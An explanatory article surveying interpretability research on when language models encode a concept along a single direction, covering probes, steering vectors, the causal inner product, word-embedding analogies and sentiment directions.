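# Which properties of a concept predict that a neural network encodes it along a single direction

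## What does it mean for a concept to be encoded along a single direction?

A neural network encodes a concept along a single direction when the internal states for the concept's different values all lie on one straight line. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, investigate which concepts are encoded this way. The idea comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". That suggested there was a gender direction, which could be added to a male word to reach its female counterpart. Researchers have since generalised this observation into the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In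 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

Neural networks encode some concepts along a single direction, but not all. Several language models, for instance, place the days of the week roughly on a circle, and no straight line passes through all the points of a circle. We need to define "encoded along a single direction" before asking which properties of a concept predict it, because researchers have used the phrase to make at least three different claims.

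### Activations, concepts and values

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. An activation in this model is therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

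A concept is a variable that can take different values. "Day of the week" is a concept, and "Monday" and "Tuesday" are two of its values. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a finite set of values. For English verb number, these are singular, plural and "not applicable", which covers words such as "consternation". *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) also allows continuous concepts, such as release date, whose values are points on a line, and colour, whose values are points in a solid. The distinction between concept and value matters because "Is it Tuesday?" is itself a two-valued concept, and a network can encode it along a single direction while needing several dimensions for the seven days together.

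Suppose a researcher collects a thousand sentences that mention Monday, records the model's activation at the word "Monday" in each, and averages the activations. This average is the centroid of the value Monday. Averaging cancels most of the variation from the rest of each sentence, so the centroids of all seven days show fairly well how the model arranges them. Subtracting the Monday centroid from the Tuesday centroid gives a difference of means, $d = \mu_{\text{Tuesday}} - \mu_{\text{Monday}}$, which estimates the direction from Monday to Tuesday.

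Researchers can instead fit a linear probe to individual activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation $x$, $w \cdot x + b$, with the weights fitted on labelled examples so that the sum predicts the concept's value. For a concept with many values, the probe computes one such score per value and picks the highest. Probing leaves the activation unchanged, whereas steering changes it while the model runs. The researcher adds a multiple of some vector $d$ to the activation, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, and checks whether the output shifts towards the chosen value.

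The way a researcher defines a concept can determine what a probe finds. Lee and colleagues describe a network that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a statement about linear representation is true or false only for a given model, layer, concept and dataset.

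### Three claims that share a name

1. The concept is linearly decodable: some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers the value.
2. The centroids of the values lie on one line.
3. Moving an activation along that line changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

Only the claim about centroids means that the network stores the concept along a single direction. Much of the published evidence concerns the other two claims. Chris Olah observes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that many results cited for the linear representation hypothesis come from either extracting information with a probe or adding a vector to influence behaviour. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) draw a similar three-way distinction for two-valued concepts and prove that a suitable way of measuring angles, the causal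 inner product, unifies the three versions. However, their proof applies only to the last layer, and a great deal of probing is done on earlier layers.

Decodability is by far the weakest of the three. Three imaginary networks could represent the seven days of the week in different ways. One places the days at the points 1 to 7 on a line, another spaces them evenly round a circle, and the third puts every day at the same distance from every other. A seven-way linear probe can be perfect in all three cases, so you can't tell the shape from 100% accuracy. On the circle and in the third network, the score for each day can be how far the activation lies along the direction from the centre to that day. On the line, day $k$ can have the score $kx - k^2/2$ at position $x$. This equals $x^2/2 - (x-k)^2/2$, so the nearest day always gets the highest score.

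Predicting a number instead of a category helps only to a limited extent. If $k$ centroids are in general position, meaning that together they span $k-1$ dimensions, a linear probe can map them to any $k$ numbers exactly. For example, one probe could number the days of the week from 1 to 7 in calendar order, and another could number them in alphabetical order just as accurately, even if neither order corresponds to anything in the layout of the centroids.

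Release years are a real example. Modell fed the names of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 into Llama 2 7B and looked for functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation could predict. These included the year itself and a set of functions that together roughly separate the decades. The decades could not be separated this way if the years lay on a straight line, because a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant along a line, so it cannot be high for the 1970s and low for both the 1960s and the 1980s. The years must therefore lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. The separation is far from clean, since the five functions that pick out decades have $R^2$ values (the share of their variation that the weighted sum predicts) of 0.34 to 0.44 on titles held out from fitting.

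Even when a concept is encoded along a single direction, the probe's weights need not point along it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector used to read the feature off. Suppose the presence of a cat adds $(1, 0)$ to a two-dimensional activation and a happy mood adds $(0.8, 0.6)$. For a cat probe's output not to depend on mood, its weights must be perpendicular to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The weights $(1, -1.33)$ meet this condition and recover the cat feature exactly, but they point 53 degrees away from the direction in which the network stores it. The closer the two stored directions are to each other, the larger this angle becomes, up to nearly 90 degrees.

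Garg and colleagues also show that linear storage does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover the features. Suppose a layer stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. A non-linear method can recover them all from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, but a linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. So neither linear decodability nor linear storage implies the other, although in practice the mistake people make is to infer storage from decodability.

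Another problem with probes is that, with enough weights, they can memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those too.

Whether the model uses what a probe finds is a separate question. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could tell these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from them, on 1,273 questions, and accuracy did not change. The same code successfully steered the model's refusals, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.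 This is limited evidence, however, because always guessing the more common class would already give the probe 66.7% accuracy. Liu cites a starker example from clinical triage, in which the internal signal ranked hazardous cases above safe ones 98% of the time, but four kinds of intervention failed to exploit it.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic attempt to separate such claims in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They studied two-digit arithmetic in three language models, testing each concept at each layer. They counted a concept as decodable if its centroids differed by more than chance, which was true in 89% of 1,620 combinations. They then tested whether the activations form a recognisable shape, whether the shape belongs to that concept or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations that they could judge on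 every count passed all the tests. The exact ratio will not carry over to other concepts, because the thresholds are strict and arithmetic is an unusual subject, but strictness alone cannot explain such a large gap.

### How much of the variation fits on one line?

Centroids computed from real activations never lie exactly on a line, so the claim needs a degree. A natural measure is the share of the variance between centroids that the best single line captures. Let $\mu_v$ be the centroid of value $v$ and $\bar{\mu}$ the mean of all the centroids. Then

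$$S = \max_{\|u\|=1} \frac{\sum_v \big(u \cdot (\mu_v - \bar{\mu})\big)^2}{\sum_v \|\mu_v - \bar{\mu}\|^2}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared distances from the centroids to their mean. The numerator is the part of that sum that remains after projecting the centroids onto a line in direction $u$, and the maximum picks the line that keeps the most. In practice, one finds this line by taking the singular value decomposition of a matrix whose rows are the centred centroids, which returns directions in order of how much of the sum they capture. Kumar and colleagues begin with the same decomposition but weight each centroid by its number of examples.

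Four toy shapes show how to read the number.

With two points, the best line passes through both, so $S$ is 100%. $S$ is also 100% for any number of evenly spaced points on a line.

For $k$ points evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, with $k$ at least 3, the squared distances from the center add up to $kr^2$. Projecting the points onto a line through the center at angle $\varphi$ reduces this total to $r^2 \sum_j \cos^2(\theta_j - \varphi)$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle of point $j$. Since $\cos^2$ averages to one half over these evenly spaced angles, the reduced total is $kr^2/2$ for every $\varphi$, so $S$ is 50% whichever line is chosen.

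A regular simplex is a shape whose $k$ corners are all equally far apart, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. It spans $k-1$ dimensions and spreads its variance equally over them, so $S = 1/(k-1)$.

| Arrangement of the centroids | Dimensions they span | Share on the best single line |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | 1 | 100% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 1 | 100% |
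| Evenly spaced points on a circle | 2 | 50% |
| Regular simplex with 4 corners | 3 | 33% |
| Regular simplex with 7 corners | 6 | 17% |

The best single direction captures 50% of the variance for seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle, and 17% for seven unrelated categories. Three values are a poor test, because three evenly spaced points on a circle form the same triangle as a simplex with three corners. Bent curves fall between a circle and a straight line. Seven points on the parabola $y = x^2/3$, at whole-number positions from $x = -3$ to $x = 3$, give 75%, so a curve with a pronounced bend can still have a fairly high share.

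Noise can distort the measure. A centroid averaged from only a few activations has random error in thousands of dimensions, almost all of them off the line, which lowers the measured share even when the true arrangement is straight. Kumar and colleagues leave out any value with fewer than 30 examples because they found that small groups give unstable estimates of spread.

The share on the best line also depends on how lengths and angles are measured. Park and colleagues point out that stretching or shearing the space of last-layer activations leaves every predicted probability unchanged if the inverse change is applied to the vectors that the model uses for its output words. Training therefore does not single out one correct way of measuring lengths and angles. The choice can matter a lot, since stretching a circle threefold in one direction raises the share on the best line from 50% to 90%.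 *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. Points on a line stay on a line under any such stretch, so a share of 100% is the same however lengths and angles are measured, but a lower share should be reported with the measure used.

### Why two values need a different test

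Any two points lie on a line, so a single direction always accounts for 100% of the difference between the two values of a concept such as male and female or true and false. That figure therefore carries no information about how the network encodes the concept. A more informative test is whether the difference vector points the same way in different contexts, for example whether the step from "king" to "queen" has the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues base their definition on this. They take counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in the concept, and say that the concept has a direction if the difference vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector.

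*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a case where this condition fails badly. The step from circle to square among red shapes is the same as the step from square to circle among blue ones. The two steps cancel when averaged over both colours, and a probe that has to work for both fails to separate circles from squares.

A milder failure is harder to spot because one probe can still decode the concept perfectly in both contexts. Suppose the red square is at $(1, 0)$, the red circle at $(-1, 0)$, the blue square at $(0, 1)$ and the blue circle at $(0, -1)$. The two difference vectors are perpendicular, so the two colors share no direction for shape. But a probe that sums the two coordinates gets $+1$ for both squares and $-1$ for both circles.

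This happens in real networks, at least in those that process images. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 vision models on changes such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old, each in several visual settings. The number three, for example, might appear as a handwritten digit, as raised fingers or as three spheres. For each change they matched similar images and measured the cosine between the difference vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors agreed more than expected by chance in 99.1% of tests within a setting, but in only 52.2% of tests between settings.

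Even 52.2% makes the models look better than they are. In one network trained on labelled images, the difference vectors for the step from two to three had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05 between settings that passed the test, so they were nearly perpendicular. However, images lack the perfect counterfactual pairs that words provide. Two handwritten digits also differ in slant and stroke, which adds noise to every difference vector and lowers the cosines.

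Parallel differences also matter for steering, which adds the same vector in every context. In the experiments in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering shifted the average output as intended but pushed 29% to 43% of individual samples the wrong way. Both that study and the later *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better where the individual difference vectors agree in direction, so the claims about geometry and behaviour are connected, though only statistically.

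### When is a multi-dimensional feature more than a bundle of directions?

Suppose a concept's centroids do spread over several dimensions. They might still break up into simpler pieces, each with a direction of its own. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates the cases. A feature, for them, is a function that assigns a vector of some dimension to each input on which it is active. They call it reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts $a$ and $b$ that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

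- The feature is separable: the two parts are statistically independent, $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The feature is two-dimensional, but it amounts to two one-dimensional features side by side.
- The feature is a mixture: the inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of the groups $b$ is always zero. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one coordinate per breed. When the poodle coordinate is on, all the others are off.

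A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. The standard example is a set of points spread continuously around a circle. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes does not change that. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so no coordinate can be zero for a sizeable fraction of inputs. Real activations satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. They concede that the definition is purely statistical, describing how the points are distributed but not what the model does with them.

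Under this definition, an unordered category with one corner per value counts as reducible because it is a mixture, but it does not lie along or near a single direction. Ten dog breeds at the corners of a regular simplex span nine dimensions, and the best-fitting line captures 11% of the variance. Guerner and colleagues likewise assign a concept with $k$ values a subspace of $k-1$ dimensions. The category is still reducible since each value has its own direction, so "is it a poodle?" needs only one dimension even though "breed" needs nine.

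Much of the dispute over the linear representation hypothesis is about this difference. Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, which means that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah considers linear behaviour the deeper property, and multi-dimensional features can have it too. Even when the weekdays form a circle, a search for Tuesday alone will find a direction for it. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in Olah's sense, since each lies in a plane, but they reject the claim that one line is enough for the whole concept.

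Six properties of a concept could plausibly predict whether a neural network encodes it along a single direction. The concept may have two opposite values, like male and female. Its values may come in ordered degrees, as sizes and dates do, or repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do. It may have many unordered values, or belong to a hierarchy, as "poodle" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". It may also be frequent in the model's training text. Lee and colleagues' list of open problems in the field includes why some concepts are encoded linearly and others are not.

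## Why do contrasts such as male and female come out as one direction?

To explain why male and female come out as one direction, we need to explain why the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues showed that if all such steps are parallel, a single direction can be used to read the concept and, after a correction, to steer it. Their result doesn't explain why training should make the steps parallel. The proposed explanations so far involve the statistics of text and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors.

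### From word vectors to a probe

A language model has one output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Let $g(y)$ be the vector for token $y$, and let $x$ be the last-layer activation after the model has read some text. The model scores each token by the dot product $x \cdot g(y)$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{x \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{x \cdot g(y')}}.$$

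The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when two tokens are compared:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = x \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big).$$

The difference between two output vectors is therefore already a linear probe for the choice between those two words. Suppose that gender has a direction in Park and colleagues' sense, so that all male-female differences are positive multiples of one vector $g_W$. Then $x \cdot g_W$ gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", of "woman" over "man" and of "actress" over "actor", each up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues call this the measurement theorem, and its proof is essentially the cancellation above.

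A probe fitted to labelled text can find a different direction from the one between paired words. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could rely partly on maleness. The direction from "king" to "roi" avoids this problem because both words refer to men.

### Why steering needs a second vector

Steering with a vector $v$ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $v \cdot (g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king}))$ and the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by $v \cdot (g(\text{roi}) - g(\text{king}))$. To change gender without changing language, $v$ must have a positive dot product with the gender direction $g_W$ and a zero dot product with the language direction. In general, $g_W$ itself does not meet the second condition.

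The same should hold for every concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that either can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-French is causally separable from male-female because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-French and English-Russian are not causally separable, because switching a word to French rules out switching it to Russian.

Park and colleagues define the steering vector $v_W$ through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The activations for the two contexts should give different probabilities for gender and the same probabilities for every causally separable concept. They prove that $v_W$ then has the dot products needed to steer gender without changing those other concepts. Adding more of $v_W$ always raises the odds of the female word in a pair, and never changes the odds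 between a French word and its English counterpart.

### The causal inner product

A concept now has two directions, $g_W$ among the output vectors and $v_W$ among the activations. Whether they coincide depends on how angles are measured. Training does not determine this, because for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $g(y)$ by $A g(y)$ and every $x$ by $(A^{-1})^\top x$ can change the angles but leaves every dot product $x \cdot g(y)$ unchanged.

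Park and colleagues therefore add a rule, based on meaning, that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. An inner product defines lengths and angles, and it always has the form $\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top M v$ for some symmetric positive definite matrix $M$. The ordinary dot product has $M = I$. A causal inner product satisfies $\langle g_W, g_Z \rangle = 0$ whenever $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable.

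With this choice, the vector $M g_W$ has a positive dot product with $g_W$ and a dot product of zero with every causally separable $g_Z$. The steering vector $v_W$ must meet the same two conditions, so $v_W = M g_W$, up to length. The proof requires enough separable concepts for their directions, together with $g_W$, to span the whole space. Otherwise several vectors would meet the conditions.

Finding $M$ directly would require thousands of known concept directions. Park and colleagues instead assume that the values of two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the token is French barely helps to predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This might not hold for a token drawn from running text, since French texts might be about men more often. Under this assumption, they prove that concept directions are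 orthogonal when $M$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, $M = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}$.

The inverse covariance is one of many matrices that work. Stretching the space separately along each concept direction keeps the directions orthogonal, so the choice of matrix has one free number per dimension, or 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking one, and use the inverse covariance because it is simple.

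### A worked example with four words

Suppose the output vectors have only two dimensions, with "king" at $(0,0)$, "queen" at $(1,1)$, "roi" at $(0,1)$ and "reine" at $(1,2)$. The step from male to female is $(1,1)$ in both languages, and the step from English to French is $(0,1)$ for both genders. Each concept has a direction, but the ordinary dot product of the two directions is 1, so they are not orthogonal.

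The mean of the four vectors is $(0.5, 1)$. Their covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the language direction by $M$ gives $(-4, 4)$, whose dot product with $(1,1)$ is 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the new inner product.

The steering vector for gender is $M(1,1)^\top = (4, 0)$. We can compare its effect with that of the gender direction by adding either the direction or half of the steering vector to the activation $(0,0)$, where each of the four words has a probability of 25%.

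| Added to the activation | Probability of a female word | Probability of a French word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Gender direction, $(1,1)$ | 88% | 73% |
| Half the steering vector, $(2,0)$ | 88% | 50% |

Both additions make a female word more likely by the same amount, but the uncorrected direction also drags the output towards French.

The example was bound to work, because the inverse covariance turns any parallelogram of four words into a square. Critics have raised a similar concern about orthogonality in real models.

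### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as verb to past tense or noun to plural. Others included male to female, country to capital, frequent to infrequent word, and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 counterfactual pairs of words, and every word was a single token in the model's vocabulary.

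For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction by averaging the differences of all the other pairs, then measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along it. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, differences from the concept's own pairs lined up with the direction clearly better than the random ones. The exception was the relation of thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats".

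Park and colleagues show histograms but give no average cosine to measure how parallel the differences were. Their result is therefore that the differences share a component, which is a much weaker finding than that they are exact multiples of one vector. The test is also lenient, because a concept can pass if its two groups of words merely lie apart. The average projection depends almost entirely on where the male words and the female words are centred, so matching "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" would hardly change it. This may be why the concept "thing to colour" passed, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", since colour words could sit together in one region of the space.

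The causal inner product made most pairs of concepts nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions largely made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did several language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters. The ordinary inner product gave similar results in Llama 2, which surprised the researchers. In Google's Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

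Directions computed from word pairs also worked on whole passages. The French-Spanish direction distinguished French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the male-female direction did not. Park and colleagues tested steering on 15 prompts that "king" would naturally complete. Adding the male-to-female steering vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. With the vector added, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman" rather than "queen".

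Word probabilities can change even when the log-odds between two languages stay fixed. Suppose we add a fifth, neutral word to the worked example at the centre of the other four, $(0.5, 1)$, and steer the activation from $(-4, 0)$, where male words dominate, to $(4, 0)$, where female words do. The odds between French and English stay even throughout, but the neutral word's probability rises from 6% to 20% at the halfway point and then falls back to 6%.

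Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, found leaks of this kind in Gemma 3 4B when they steered by adding a probe's weights to the activation. When they steered verbs such as "maintain" towards "maintains", the unrelated word "to" gained a large share of the probability. They instead propose moving in small steps and recomputing the covariance of the output vectors at each step, with every word weighted by its current probability. This preserved the probabilities of unrelated words better for all the concepts they tried. The steering vector $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1} g_W$ makes the same correction for the special case in which all words are equally likely. Because word probabilities change with context, no single inner product can be right for every context.

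### What the theory cannot predict

The theory covers concepts that have two values and can be identified from the output word. It requires counterfactual pairs and enough causally separable concepts to span the space. The days of the week don't qualify because they have more than two values, though members of the same group later extended the theory to categories and hierarchies. The theory sets no condition on how often the words appear in the training text.

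The theorems assume parallel differences and derive what follows if a concept has a direction, so they could not have been used to predict that the male-to-female contrast would have one in Llama 2 or that the thing-to-part contrast would not.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, prove exactly what the premise amounts to. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel if and only if there is a non-zero constant $\beta$ such that, in every context,

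$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \beta \, \log \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid x)}{P(\text{man} \mid x)}.$$

Strictly, this makes the steps parallel only in the part of the space that affects predictions. Since the condition depends only on probabilities, two models that make identical predictions either both have the parallel steps or neither does, even if their weights are completely different.

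This makes it a question about the text rather than the network. English does not satisfy the condition perfectly. In a chess manual, "queen" can be a much likelier next word than "king" where "woman" is no likelier than "man". A model that predicts such passages well can have steps that are only roughly parallel. The remaining question is why the two log-odds rise and fall together in most other contexts.

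### Independent concepts and the pull of gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a simplified model of text. In this model, a list of two-valued concepts, such as royal/common and male/female, determines the next word, and each combination of values has its own word. The context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

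Consider only the contexts that leave gender open, and suppose that the log-odds of female over male are the same number $a$ in all of them and for every pair of words. For each such context,

$$x \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big) = a = x \cdot \big(g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})\big).$$

If two vectors have the same dot product with every activation in a set, their difference is perpendicular to every activation in it. So the two steps are equal, and therefore parallel, within the space that these contexts span.

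The log-odds match in this way if gender is independent of all the other concepts. If it depends directly on $n$ of them, $a$ can differ for each combination of their values. Jiang and colleagues prove that the steps then lie in a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions, so three such dependencies allow up to eight.

Concepts in real text are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument for contexts that fix the concept. When the text has established that a person is male, the probability of a female word should be zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of male and female words further apart. For every male-female word pair, the vector from the male word to the female word therefore has a dot product that keeps growing with the activation for "female" contexts and keeps getting more negative with the activation for "male"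 contexts.

Training amounts to a classification problem in which every pair of words has to separate the same two activations. If the activations stay fixed while gradient descent trains the output vectors, the difference between each pair's output vectors grows without limit and turns towards the direction that separates the two activations by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair. For example, if two differences start out perpendicular, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and training adds $(10,10)$ to both, they end up at $(11,10)$ and $(10,11)$, with a cosine of 0.995.

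This argument has the advantage of not requiring independence, but its proof covers only one concept at a time, separated from the rest of next-word prediction. The steps also become exactly parallel only in the limit of infinite training.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial data with three to seven randomly linked concepts. For the output vectors, the average cosine between a concept's steps was 0.97 to 1.00. But the links were weak, since each concept had a probability of 30% to 70% whatever the values of the concepts it depended on, so we learn little from the experiment about strongly correlated concepts. The steps were also less aligned when many combinations of values were missing from the data, as they are in any real vocabulary. With 12 concepts, the average cosine fell to 0.90 for output vectors and 0.55 for activations.

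The evidence from a real model is weaker. Jiang and colleagues ran pairs of sentences that differ in only one or two words through Llama 2 7B, and compared the difference between the two activations with the difference between the output vectors of the changed words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones, a small gap in the predicted direction. A low cosine is compatible with the theory of parallel steps, because a concept's direction in the activations need not be parallel to its direction in the output vectors. In the worked example with four words, the cosine between these two directions is 0.71.

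### Parallelograms from word counts

In word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly equal to the step from "king" to "queen". The four words therefore roughly form a parallelogram, and $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{man}) + g(\text{woman})$ is close to $g(\text{queen})$. Classic embedding methods learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other, so the parallelogram must somehow come from those counts.

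Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain how a contrast can come out as one direction. They describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. In an example with invented numbers, words that agree on royalty appear together 1.5 times as often as chance, and words that disagree appear together 0.5 times as often. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Because the attributes act independently, their factors multiply, so "king" and "queen" appear together $1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$ times as often as chance, and "king" and "woman" $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times as often.

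Successful methods such as GloVe fit the dot products of word vectors to the logarithms of such ratios. A logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each attribute. Write $r = \pm 1$ for a word's royalty and $s = \pm 1$ for its gender. The logarithm of the ratio for two words is then

$$\text{constant} + 0.55\, r r' + 0.20\, s s',$$

where $0.55 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1.5/0.5)$ and $0.20 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1.2/0.8)$. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors of the form $(0.74\,r,\ 0.45\,s)$. "King" is at $(0.74, -0.45)$, "queen" at $(0.74, 0.45)$, "man" at $(-0.74, -0.45)$ and "woman" at $(-0.74, 0.45)$. Both steps from male to female are $(0, 0.90)$. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the steps are exactly equal for any number of attributes and any strength of effect, including when one value is rarer than the other.

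Without the logarithm, the result holds only for weak effects. Vectors that reproduce the raw ratios in full need an extra coordinate for the product of royalty and gender. When gender changes, this coordinate moves in opposite directions for royals and commoners, so the cosine between their gender steps drops to 0.33. If royalty changed the counts by only 5% either way, the cosine would be 0.90. Using word counts from Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from logarithms gave more correct answers on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions than vectors built from raw ratios.

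The model also explains an odd earlier finding that the analogy survives when researchers delete every co-occurrence of a male word with its female counterpart from the counts. The gender direction also depends on how "king" and "queen" co-occur with all the other words, which the deletion leaves in place. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words, and deleting all pairs that differ only in gender affects just 256 of the 65,536 entries in the table of counts. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the analogies still worked after Korchinski and colleagues discarded 85% of the possible words and added noise to the remaining counts.

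This derivation depends on the attribute having only two values, which a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, can describe. Korchinski and colleagues also consider attributes with a neutral third value, such as the gender of "table", and find that this value adds a second direction at right angles to the first. Suppose that words at the same pole appear together 1.55 times as often as expected by chance, words at opposite poles 0.55 times, two neutral words 1.2 times, and a neutral word with a polar one 0.9 times. Vectors that reproduce these ratios form a triangle, and the best single line captures 77% of the variance between the three values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) distinguish more broadly between weakly correlated discrete attributes, which lead to parallelograms, and continuous ones such as the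 time of year, which lead to curves and circles.

Real vocabularies don't fully fit the model. Korchinski and colleagues point out that words like "bank" have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. Independence is also a strong assumption. If being female changes which words appear near a word for a royal differently from how it changes those near a word for a commoner, the logarithm gains a term for the combination, and the step from male to female is no longer the same for royals and commoners. The argument of Jiang and colleagues suggests that gradient descent would make the two steps more alike again. Neither group measured how strongly two concepts must be correlated before a large language model stops giving each of them a single direction.

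## Do two opposite poles guarantee a single direction?

Word statistics and gradient descent can explain why a network encodes male and female along a single direction, because switching from one to the other changes the surrounding text in much the same way for every pair of words. Whether other opposites, such as good and bad or true and false, also get a single direction should depend on whether switching poles has the same effect in every context. Pairs of opposites differ a great deal in how consistent that effect is.

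### Sentiment

Sentiment is the best-documented success. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of 2026. They filled a template for film reviews with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"), and had the model complete the sentence "This movie is". From the activations at the adjectives, they estimated a sentiment direction in five ways:

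- the difference of means between positive and negative adjectives
- the line between the centres of two clusters found without labels
- the direction along which the activations vary most, also found without labels
- the weights of a linear probe
- a direction trained so that swapping the activation's component along it reverses the model's verdict

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine below 0.03 with each of them. Some agreement was to be expected, because all the words were adjectives of praise or blame and differed systematically in little else.

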